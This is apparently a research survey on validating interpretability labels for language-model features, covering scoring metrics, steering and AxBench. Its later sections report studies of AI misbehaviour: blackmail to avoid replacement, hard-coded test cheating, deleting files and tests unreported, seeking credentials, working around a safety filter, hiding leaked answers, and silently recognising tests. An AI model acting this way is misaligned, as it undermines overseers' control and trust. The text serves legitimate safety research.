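Many labels come only from the passages that activate a feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose top passages were all about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The label based on those passages scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When the labelling model received passages from the whole range of activation strengths, it added words such as "buff" and "Buffy" to the label, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. The feature seems to respond partly to spelling, which is hard to tell from its top passages alone.

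On average, labels written from passages across the whole activation range scored better than labels written from the top passages alone. Labels from the top passages were good at rejecting passages where the feature was inactive, but they missed many weak activations. For one feature, however, the top passages produced the better label. It was clearly about food and leftovers and scored 0.89 on both tests, while the label from the whole range was a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57 and 0.54.

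*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports the same pattern, with an average precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.64. Recall was lower because the labels described the passages that activated each feature most strongly, which often came from only one or a few languages. If the feature fired on half of the test passages, as is usual, the same error rates would give a precision of only about 0.05 for a feature that fires on 1% of ordinary passages.

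Scoring on top passages hides these problems. Simulation scores often come from a "top-and-random" sample, which mixes the passages that activate a feature most strongly with randomly chosen ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on random passages alone, although SAE features still scored higher than the baselines. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons more strictly, by checking whether each neuron activates on all the texts that refer to the labelled concept and on no others. Even the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates.

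A label can also name something that merely accompanies the real concept. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, give the example of a unit in a vision model that responds to cartons but gets the label "cat", because cats often sit in cartons. To avoid this, they show the labelling model similar images that do not activate the unit, such as cats without cartons. The equivalent for an anger feature would be to include sad or disgusted passages that do not activate it.

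Another remedy is to create new examples from the label. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two candidate labels for one vision neuron, both based on images that activated it strongly. They used an image generator to make pictures matching each label. The neuron responded strongly to 98% of the pictures for "curly dense coat" but only 26% of those for a label about small round whiskers. This test exposes labels that are wrong or too broad, but not ones that are too narrow. For example, "black cat" would pass for a neuron that responds to all cats, because the neuron would respond to generated pictures of black cats.

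### The interpretability illusion

A label can fit one collection of text and fail on another. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion in 2021, after studying an early language model called BERT. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, or a direction in the model's activation space, often shared a clear theme in one dataset but a different theme in another. This happened partly because each dataset covers only a narrow range of the sentences people could write.

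Suppose a feature responds to emphatic language. The passages that activate it most would be angry on a forum full of arguments and jubilant in sports reports. A researcher who used only the forum would label the feature "anger", and testing the label on new passages from the same forum would seem to confirm it. The emotion classifier that passed its held-out test and then failed on natural documents had the same weakness.

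*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) measures how much scores depend on the sample, using labels for individual weights instead of SAE features. Retesting the labels on new samples of text shows how much of the spread in scores persists, a share the paper calls reliability:

reliability = spread that persists across samples / total spread

In models trained so that most weights are zero, reliability was about 85% to 90%. In a conventional pretrained model it was just over half, so nearly half of the apparent differences between weights came from the choice of text. These figures don't carry over to SAE features, but researchers could easily run the same test on those features. Testing each label on several kinds of text would also help catch the illusion.

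### Sanity checks for the scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 scoring metrics in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, using units whose correct concept was known or well approximated. They tested each metric by damaging the correct labels in two ways. The missing labels test removes the concept from a random half of the inputs that have it, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds the concept to random inputs until twice as many have it, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound metric should give the damaged label a lower score.

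For the feature that fires on 100 of 10,000 passages, a perfect label has an F1 of 1. The extra labels test adds 100 wrong passages, which lowers precision to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67. Balanced accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.5%, because the additions are about 1% of the 9,900 passages where the feature doesn't fire. For a feature that fires on one passage in 1,000, it falls only to 99.95%. Oikarinen and colleagues counted only drops above 0.1 percentage points, so balanced accuracy would not detect the extra labels in this second case.

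The table shows how often selected metrics detected the damage, averaged over real units in vision and language models. To pass, a metric had to detect it more than 90% of the time on both tests, and on simulated units that matched their concept perfectly.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Correlation on a random sample | 99% | 100% | Pass |
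| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fail |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | Fail |
| Correlation on a top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | Fail |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Two other metrics, cosine similarity and intersection over union, passed. Intersection over union is the number of inputs with both the concept and the activation, divided by the number with at least one of them.

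Much of current practice uses scoring methods that fail these tests. Detection and fuzzing report accuracy on balanced samples or AUC, and simulation often uses top-and-random samples. Correlation passes when the sample is random, so its failure on top-and-random samples comes from the sampling rather than the formula. The tests introduce random errors, whereas a real label's errors are systematic. However, Oikarinen and colleagues found nearly identical results when they replaced the random additions with real broader categories.

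They also measured how well each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for units with known functions, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. Correlation scored 0.88, F1 0.81, balanced accuracy 0.80, and correlation on top-and-random samples 0.66. Balanced accuracy is therefore useful for rejecting clearly wrong labels but much less useful for choosing between "anger" and "negative emotion", the kind of choice that matters for emotion features.

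### Good scores from a random network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models with random weights, where there is almost nothing to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing, using AUC.

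In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, which fits Trenton Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that the scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. The scores were then close to chance, so the other scores were not simply the result of spurious labels passing the scoring step.

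The control suggests that features can score well by responding to particular tokens. A random network has learned nothing about language, but it still turns the same token into similar activations each time. An SAE trained on those activations can learn a feature that fires on "angry", and a labelling model can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues checked this by computing the entropy of each feature's activation over the tokens in its top passages. Entropy is low when a feature fires on only a few different tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, so features there responded to a wider range of tokens. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise this way.

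The SAEs may still be working correctly. A random network carries information about which token it has read, and the SAE may capture that information accurately. Heap and colleagues make this point and don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models. They also cite an experiment on transformers trained on chess games, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The scores are also sensitive to some failures. When Paulo and colleagues left the SAE itself untrained, the median fuzzing score was only 0.55.

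These replies are a stronger defense of SAEs than of the scores. A feature that fires on the words "angry" and "furious" could score highly for the label "anger" even if the model has no general representation of anger. Checking the feature's entropy would help, and so would testing it on stories that never name the emotion, like those used to build emotion vectors.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's writing direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. For Gemma 2 2B, labels for these features scored 0.88 on a balanced detection test, compared with 0.90 for labels from an ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores do not show that an SAE has found meaningful directions.

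That conclusion is sound, but the restricted SAE is less random than its description suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, almost every useful direction is nearly perpendicular to a random start, so training could still move features substantially toward useful directions. The encoder, which determines when each feature fires, also trained freely. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's directions at random values instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The score therefore detects random firing patterns, but it is weak evidence about the directions.

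### Intruder tests

A low score can mean that the feature is incoherent or that the label is poor. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) separates these possibilities by leaving out the label. A person or model reads five passages and has to find the one on which the feature doesn't fire. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of the small model SmolLM2 and averaged 64% accuracy. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Accuracy rose to 78% when the four passages came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations.

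Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task, and its scores for each feature had a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. The two human judges had a correlation of 0.87 with each other on a smaller set of 40 features, so a strong model can replace a human judge reasonably well. The small Llama 3.1 8B could not, with an accuracy of 27% and a correlation of 0.52. The human scores also correlated well with fuzzing scores (0.77) but less well with detection scores (0.48). This is encouraging for using fuzzing to measure how coherent features are, though the human judges were the researchers who designed the test.

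In a variation, all five passages activated the same feature, but the intruder activated it at a different range of strengths. If a feature meant one thing and was either on or off, finding the intruder would be a guess, with a 20% chance of success. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak passage among four strong ones 51% of the time, but a strong passage among four weak ones only about 13% of the time. Many features therefore change their meaning with strength, and a single label based on the strongest passages will often be wrong about the weak ones.

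Intruder tests measure whether the passages that activate a feature have something recognisable in common, even if no short phrase describes it. They do not identify what the passages share, so a feature that fires on angry passages and one that fires on exclamation marks could both score 100%. Because the intruders are ordinary passages that activate other features, the test is also easier than telling anger from a closely related emotion.

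### Matching features to human annotations

Another option is to start with data that people have already annotated. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* for SAEs trained on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. One of their datasets has bird photographs with annotations such as "striped belly", and the other has everyday scenes with lists of the objects in them. For each annotation, they look for the feature that fires on the same images and score the match with F1.

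Feature splitting makes this one-to-one matching too strict, so they also allow a small group of features to match one annotation. The procedure works as follows:

1. Choose the feature that best matches the annotated images.
2. Set aside the images on which it fires, and choose the feature that best matches the rest.
3. Treat the group as firing when any of its features fires.
4. Stop when another feature would no longer raise the group's F1, or when the group reaches its maximum size, usually three.

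Suppose ten images show a striped belly. Feature A fires on six of them and on nothing else, which gives an F1 of 0.75. Feature B fires on three of the remaining four and on one image without stripes. Together they fire on ten images, nine of which show a striped belly, and F1 rises to 0.90.

Larger dictionaries match more annotations by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Groups of features matched the annotations better than single features in nearly every case. Still, every SAE scored well below a linear probe trained on the same bird annotations, so the features capture only part of the information about those annotations in the model's activations.

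A match may still depend on something that accompanies the annotation, such as a background typical of striped birds. Klotz and colleagues therefore had an image editor change one property at a time, for instance turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and checked the results by hand. Their targeted attribute perturbation alignment score, or TAPAScore, is

TAPAScore = change in firing for the added property − change in firing for the removed property

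If the edit raises the share of images on which the "spotted" features fire by 50 percentage points and lowers the share for the "plain" features by 30 points, the score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. The edit is similar to the one in the Tylenol prompts, where only the dose changed.

TAPAScore fell almost to zero for untrained SAEs and random activations. The matching score also fell clearly, while an existing measure of whether each feature has a single meaning barely changed. The two new scores sometimes disagreed. With TopK SAEs on the bird images, matching improved as dictionaries grew to 2,048 features, but TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. Features in the larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but responded less reliably when the property itself changed. Klotz and colleagues recommend using moderately sized dictionaries and both scores together.

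Annotation matching fixes the concept in advance, so a labelling model cannot invent a theme. But a feature for something nobody annotated gets no credit, which removes part of the reason for using an SAE. The method's accuracy also depends on the annotations, which are more reliable for a striped belly than for an emotion. A text version would also need pairs of passages that differ only in one emotion, which are hard to write.

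## Testing a label by changing the activation

A label can perfectly predict when a feature fires even if the model never uses that feature. Layers compute far more than any one answer requires, so a probe can detect information that no later part of the model uses. Similarly, a barometer predicts rain, but moving its needle does not change the weather. Researchers therefore change the activation and observe the effect on the output.

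Sofroniew and colleagues found that projections onto the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the model's preferences among activities about equally well across layers. But adding these vectors to the activations strongly affected preferences only in the middle layers. In the other layers, the probes detected information that had little influence on the choice from that layer on.

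### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a direction to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + α · N · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the activation, v is the emotion vector, and N is the average length of residual-stream activations at that layer over a large set of texts. The strength α is therefore a fraction of the average activation length. If N is 100, a strength of 0.05 adds a vector of length 5. If this vector is at right angles to an activation of average length, adding it turns the activation by about 3 degrees. A strength of 0.5 turns it by about 27 degrees. A negative α subtracts the emotion vector.

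Ablation removes whatever the activation already has along a direction. With u as the vector scaled to length 1,

h′ = h − (h · u) u

Researchers set an SAE feature's strength to zero by subtracting that strength times the feature's writing direction from the activation. They can also fix the strength at a chosen value (clamping) or copy it from another text (activation patching).

Steering tests whether adding a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. A weak ablation effect is hard to interpret because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. When Shu and colleagues removed emotion features from their models, the models lost the largest share of their correct answers on fear and the smallest on disgust. They suggest that disgust depends less on any single set of features, so the small effect doesn't mean that the disgust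 features are mislabelled. Steering can push activations to values that never occur when the model processes ordinary text, and the model's response may then be poor evidence of how it normally works.

Sofroniew and colleagues first steered Claude with emotion vectors at strength 0.5 while it continued the words "He feels". This made the matching emotion word more likely and the other emotion words less likely. When Claude continued "I feel", related words became more likely too. For example, adding the "desperate" vector also made "angry", "guilty", "afraid" and "nervous" more likely. The researchers then steered Claude while asking "What just happened?", to see whether the vectors carried plots from the stories used to build them. Claude did not invent any such events, and mostly replied that it had no context.

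Steering can also help correct a label. In one prompt, a character named David owes $30,000 to a man who has threatened to kill him. Without steering, David said he was afraid. When the researchers added the vector built from characters who hide their fear, he insisted he was not afraid of anything. This fits their view that the vector represents deflecting an emotion rather than feeling it privately.

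### Preferences between activities

For the preference experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities and had Claude choose between two at a time in 4,032 comparisons. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used in chess to rate each player from the results of their games. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

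Activities tended to have higher Elo scores when the words describing them had stronger "blissful" projections (r = 0.71), and lower scores when those words had stronger "hostile" projections (r = −0.74).

To test whether the vectors influence the choices, the researchers divided the activities into two equal groups and steered only on the words of one group, at strength 0.5 in the middle layers. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would win about 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector had predicted preferences beforehand. The correlation was 0.87 in the base model, before its training as an assistant.

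This is good evidence that the directions influence the model's choices, but much weaker evidence for giving them 35 separate emotion labels. A vector's ability to predict preferences was correlated with the emotion's valence, as rated by a language model (r = 0.76). Suppose the choice depends only on a pleasantness direction, (1, 0), and that "blissful" points along (0.8, 0.6) and "proud" along (0.8, −0.6). The cosine between the two emotions is only 0.28, yet adding either one raises pleasantness by the same amount. The experiment would then repeatedly show that pleasant directions raise preferences, but it would not test what distinguishes bliss from pride.

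Some of the 212 points may also come from steering so strong that it erased what the activity was, rather than from a more favourable view of it. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude describe some of the activities while they steered it. With "blissful" at a strength of 0.3, Claude called defrauding elderly people delightful and heartwarming. At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, its description was about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud.

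### Blackmail

In the blackmail experiment, Claude plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns from the inbox that the company will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of this is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone.

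They first compared six variations of the prompt, with 50 runs each. The "desperate" vector tended to be more active, and "calm" less active, on the variations that led to more blackmail. They then steered with both vectors. In one scenario, the rates were:

| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" at +0.05 | 72% |
| "Calm" at −0.05 | 66% |
| "Desperate" at −0.05 | 0% |
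| "Calm" at +0.05 | 0% |

General disruption could explain a fall in blackmail, since blackmail takes some planning, but it doesn't explain a rise from 22% to 72% well, especially when reversing the vector's sign lowers the rate to zero. The steering strength is also only a tenth of that used in the preference experiment, so the model is more likely to be working normally.

Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that valence alone does not drive the behaviour. That seems right, but the reductions are hard to interpret because an arbitrary vector of the same length might have reduced blackmail too.

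Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model's written reasoning showed fewer moral reservations. Adding "desperate" also increased blackmail. Nervousness and desperation are both unpleasant and tense, so if both directions represented only unpleasant tension, subtracting "nervous" should have had the opposite effect from adding "desperate". The blackmail results therefore support distinctions between emotions better than the preference results do.

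Adding anger made blackmail more common up to a strength of about +0.025 and less common above that. At +0.1, the model announced the affair to the whole company, which gave up its leverage over the executive. Strongly subtracting "calm" often had the same result. The scoring does not count announcing the affair as blackmail, so the measured blackmail rate can fall without the behaviour improving.

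### Reward hacking

In the reward-hacking experiment, Claude had to write code to pass a set of tests that no honest solution could satisfy. It could report the problem or cheat. Across seven such tasks, raising the steering strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 increased the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. The same change for "calm" reduced the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

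In one task, Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers. The time limit for 100,000 numbers was 0.0001 seconds, and Python's built-in function took about five times as long. Without steering, Claude cheated in 30% of runs. With steering toward "desperate" at +0.05, it cheated in every run. In one of these steered runs, Claude noticed that most of the test lists had evenly spaced numbers, so it wrote a function that checked at most ten entries for this pattern and then applied a shortcut formula. The function would give a wrong total, with no warning, for a list that broke the pattern later on.

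The text of this run showed no desperation. Subtracting "calm" at the same strength also led to cheating in every run, but in the example that Sofroniew and colleagues give, the text contained capitals, self-interruptions and explicit doubts about whether the model was supposed to cheat. They take this contrast as evidence that an emotion representation can influence behaviour without appearing in the text. This may well be true, and it would matter to anyone who monitors a model by reading its output. But the label is harder to check when the output doesn't look desperate, because the steering result then shows only that the direction increases cheating. A direction for urgency or determination might do the same, as might one for a situation such as having few options left.

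### Why an effect does not settle the name

Suppose a behaviour depends on the dot product of the activation with some vector w that the model's later layers read. Steering along a direction u of length 1 changes this dot product by

change = α · N · (w · u)

The effect depends only on how far u overlaps with w, so every direction with the same overlap has the same effect, whatever its label. Most of u could be irrelevant to the behaviour. Small changes to a real model's activations often behave roughly this way, although the anger result shows that real models are not this simple.

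Different controls would exclude different explanations:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Reported by Sofroniew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Same vector, opposite sign | Any disturbance has this effect | Yes |
| Other emotions | Any emotion has this effect | Yes, including happy, sad, angry and nervous |
| Close neighbours, such as "trapped" for "desperate" | Several names fit equally well | Not discussed |
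| Random directions of equal length | Any disturbance has this effect | No |
| Non-emotional directions, such as urgency or task difficulty | The cause is something that accompanies the emotion | No |

The emotion deflection vectors partly substitute for the missing controls. Steering with them had modest or insignificant effects on blackmail, so not every direction computed from emotional text changes it. But these vectors are few and unusual, and they are still about emotion.

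Random directions would be the easiest control to add and the least demanding. In a space with 4,608 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.015 with any given vector, so adding it will barely change the activation along most of the directions the model uses. An emotion vector should easily have a larger effect. A harder test would use the difference in activations between two ordinary sets of texts, such as legal documents and recipes, scaled to the same length as the emotion vector. The model uses directions like that, so it would be more informative if they left blackmail and cheating unchanged.

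Comparing a label with others of similar meaning would test it most directly, but this works only if their vectors differ enough. In Gemma 2 27B, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" are so close that adding a vector of length 5 along one moves the activation by about 4.9 along the other, so steering can hardly distinguish the two labels. It could perhaps distinguish "desperate" from "stressed" or "stubborn", which would rule out some of the competing explanations.

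Outside researchers would have to run these controls on open models. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the direction of the valence axis changed considerably between layers. They left steering to future work, but they ask whether a vector computed at one layer would still steer the model at another.

### AxBench

Tests on a few chosen concepts cannot show how well a method works in general. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on a much larger set. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the automatically written labels of public SAE features.

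For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote texts that expressed it, and the Gemma model's ordinary replies served as negative examples. The supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept. The detection test used about 72 more, including difficult negatives that used a related word in a different sense. The score is the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the steering test, each method had to bring the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

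score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a combined score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the combined score 0, so a method that repeats the concept instead of answering cannot score well. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
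|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen on labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

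Simple baselines beat SAEs at both detecting concepts and steering. Difference of means, which is essentially how researchers build emotion vectors, detected concepts as well as any other method and steered better than SAE features did. Its steering score was still low compared with asking for the concept in the prompt, which scored about 1.07 in the 9-billion-parameter model.

The linear probe practically tied for first place in detection but came close to last in steering, which makes it the clearest evidence against judging a direction by how well it reads a concept. This fits the earlier distinction between reading and writing vectors, since quirks that help a classifier may do nothing when added back to the model. Word counts alone scored 0.914 on detection, so much of that test can be solved from vocabulary, without the model's activations.

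SAE features scored poorly at detection partly because of their labels. Each feature was tested on the concept in its own label, and the score was only 0.695. When Wu and colleagues instead used the labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the score rose to 0.917, so the dictionaries often contained a suitable feature with a different label. They note that the automatic labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss broader ideas. But steering with the better detectors worked slightly worse, so describing more accurately when a feature fires was not enough to improve steering.

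### Choosing SAE features by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*: some features mainly respond to a concept in the input, while others mainly promote it in the output. A feature that fires on the word "angry" won't necessarily make the model write anything angry.

"SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features" gives each feature two scores, both based on the tokens that the feature's direction makes most likely when multiplied by the model's output matrix. The input score measures whether the feature fires on those tokens, and the output score measures whether steering with the feature makes the model produce them. In Gemma 2 models, features with high output scores steered significantly better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

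In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) combined this output score with better labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they looked for the tag whose posts activated it most consistently. They dropped rare tags and features with low output scores, kept the 50 best matches, and tested them on AxBench's steering task with Gemma 2 9B.

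On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which had scored about 0.6 in that model, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 for SAE features. Prompting still worked better. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 randomly chosen features with their original labels, they scored close to AxBench's low results, so an easier test does not explain the improvement.

The output score mattered less than expected. Leaving it out reduced performance only modestly, so features chosen because they fire on posts about a topic mostly also made the model write about that topic. This is encouraging for labels based on human annotations, but it is in tension with AxBench, where choosing features by detection did not improve steering. The choice of concepts may explain the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best matches among common topics, whereas AxBench sampled from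 all kinds of automatic labels, and prompting also scored higher on the simpler topics. Because Jørgensen and Hansen tested well-chosen SAE features, their result doesn't show that a typical feature can steer.

They also tune the strength separately for each feature and present this as an improvement over AxBench, which they say uses one value for all features. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept, so separate tuning is unlikely to explain the gain.

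Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering can confirm a feature's true label. The case is stronger for baseball than for desperation, because a reader can see whether a text is about baseball. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge gave zero points for the concept to several outputs that matched the label or came very close.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing only the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Features whose directions closely resemble a probe for the target behaviour tend to steer about equally well, as one would expect if the SAE had split one concept into several features. Including these features may improve steering, but if several features with different labels push the model the same way, the effect alone cannot show which label is right.

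## Using several tools on one model

A label is easier to trust when different tools, applied to the same activations, indicate the same concept. The best public example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic used emotion vectors, SAE features and an activation verbaliser, a language model that describes an activation in free text. But it seldom reported results from all three for the same behaviour, and its analyses of misbehaviour used early versions of the model.

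### What each tool showed

| Situation | Emotion vectors | SAE features | Activation verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive or overreaching actions | Positive emotions made destructive actions more likely | Security risk, unsafe code, policy violation | Risk, but also a sense that the action was legitimate |
| Covering up a violation | Not reported | Concealment, strategic manipulation | Avoiding detection |
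| Deleting a test file against instructions | Not reported | Rule-breaking, but nothing about grading | Worry about a grader |
| Safety tests | Not reported | Not reported | Signs that the model recognised a test |
| Repeated failure at a task | Desperation rose, then fell once a shortcut appeared | Not reported | Not reported |
| Questions about the model's own circumstances | Less sadness than with distressed users | Hidden emotions, acting | Not reported |
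| Choosing between tasks | Arousal predicted preference, valence did not | Complex intellectual tasks | Not reported |

The first row has the most evidence. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without being asked, and cut them off just before that step. It then had the model continue each session many times while steering it. The "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration, paranoia and personality traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the opposite effect. In sessions without steering, positive emotion vectors were likewise more active just before a destructive action.

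In one session where the model overreached, it lacked the credentials it needed and searched a running program's memory for them. SAE features for security risks and unsafe code became active, and the verbaliser's descriptions included the words "longshot" and "risky". The two tools agreed less in another session, where a safety filter blocked the model from adding a dangerous permission and the model planned a way around it. Features labelled as policy violation and secrecy were active, but the verbaliser described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic reconciles the two results by suggesting that the features track the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so is wrong. That may be right, but it narrows the meaning of "policy violation" to fit the verbaliser's output.

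Both adding and subtracting the "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced the model's search for credentials. Subtracting it led the model to pursue the task by ordinary means, while adding it led the model to flag the task as unsafe and refuse. A feature's label can therefore be correct even if adding and subtracting the feature don't have opposite effects. Anthropic thinks this feature represents both the risky action and its bad connotations, and that the connotations have the stronger effect at high steering strength.

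The two cover-ups are the most worrying episodes. In one, the model used code that erased itself to gain permissions it wasn't supposed to have. In the other, it accidentally found the answer to its task in records it had been told not to read, then submitted the leaked number with a wider margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search that exposed the answer, and features for cheating became active only once the answer appeared. This is useful evidence for those labels, because the features stayed inactive during an accident that looked much like cheating from the outside.

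The only reported results on repeated failure come from emotion vectors. When the model tried to prove an unprovable inequality, activation of the "desperate" vector rose and stayed high until the model settled on a trivial special case. It rose again briefly when the model doubted this approach, and activation of the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. In another episode, the model tried a broken tool 847 times and got nothing back. Activation of the "desperate" vector increased gradually, but the model was also writing code comments such as "This is getting desperate", so the vector may partly have tracked the model's own words.

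### Where the tools disagreed

Anthropic ran the verbaliser at the start of the model's replies in simulated safety tests. In 7.6% of turns, the model seemed to recognise that it was in a test, mostly without saying so. In ordinary coding sessions, this happened in only seven of about 2,700 turns. Anthropic also built a conventional probe for the same concept, using prompts that called the situation a test and prompts that did not. The probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's results, so the two tools mostly flagged different turns. Anthropic was more confident in the turns that both flagged.

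Steering gave better evidence that evaluation awareness matters. When Anthropic suppressed directions related to it, misaligned behaviour became moderately more common, mainly because the model helped people with misuse more often. As a control, Anthropic also suppressed directions computed from ordinary sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Doing so had smaller or insignificant effects. The blackmail and cheating experiments lacked this kind of control.

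The tools also disagreed about the deleted test file. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention this in its report. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, but no SAE feature for grading was active. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser and suspects that the SAE was too small to learn the feature. That is plausible, since SAEs miss some concepts. But the prompt stated that most of the model's reward came from passing the tests, so a verbaliser could also have guessed that grading was relevant. Anthropic did not test whether awareness of grading influenced what the model did.

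Emotion vectors and SAE features appear together mainly in the welfare assessment. Anthropic asked the model 450 questions about its circumstances, such as how it felt about a conversation ending, and compared emotion vectors with a language model's ratings of the replies. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. In one reply, the model described "something that functions like resistance" and denied that it was distress. The rater gave this reply low scores for negative emotion, but vectors for depression were two standard deviations above their average. SAE features labelled "fake smiles" and "hidden struggle" were also active on some replies. Anthropic found that they clustered around passages where the model wrote about performing contentment, so they probably reflect the topic of the text rather than concealed feelings.

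### How an activation verbaliser works

The verbaliser is one half of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that Anthropic described in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. Like an SAE, an NLA learns by rebuilding activations, but it has to pass them through a written description instead of a list of feature strengths. Each training step goes as follows:

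1. The researchers insert an activation h into the verbaliser's prompt, in place of the vector for a special token.
2. The verbaliser writes a description z, usually four or five short passages.
3. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. The reconstructor's weights change to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

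Both models start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − mean activation‖²

If the average squared distance is 0.5 between activations and their mean, and 0.15 between activations and their reconstructions, the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the mean would score 0.

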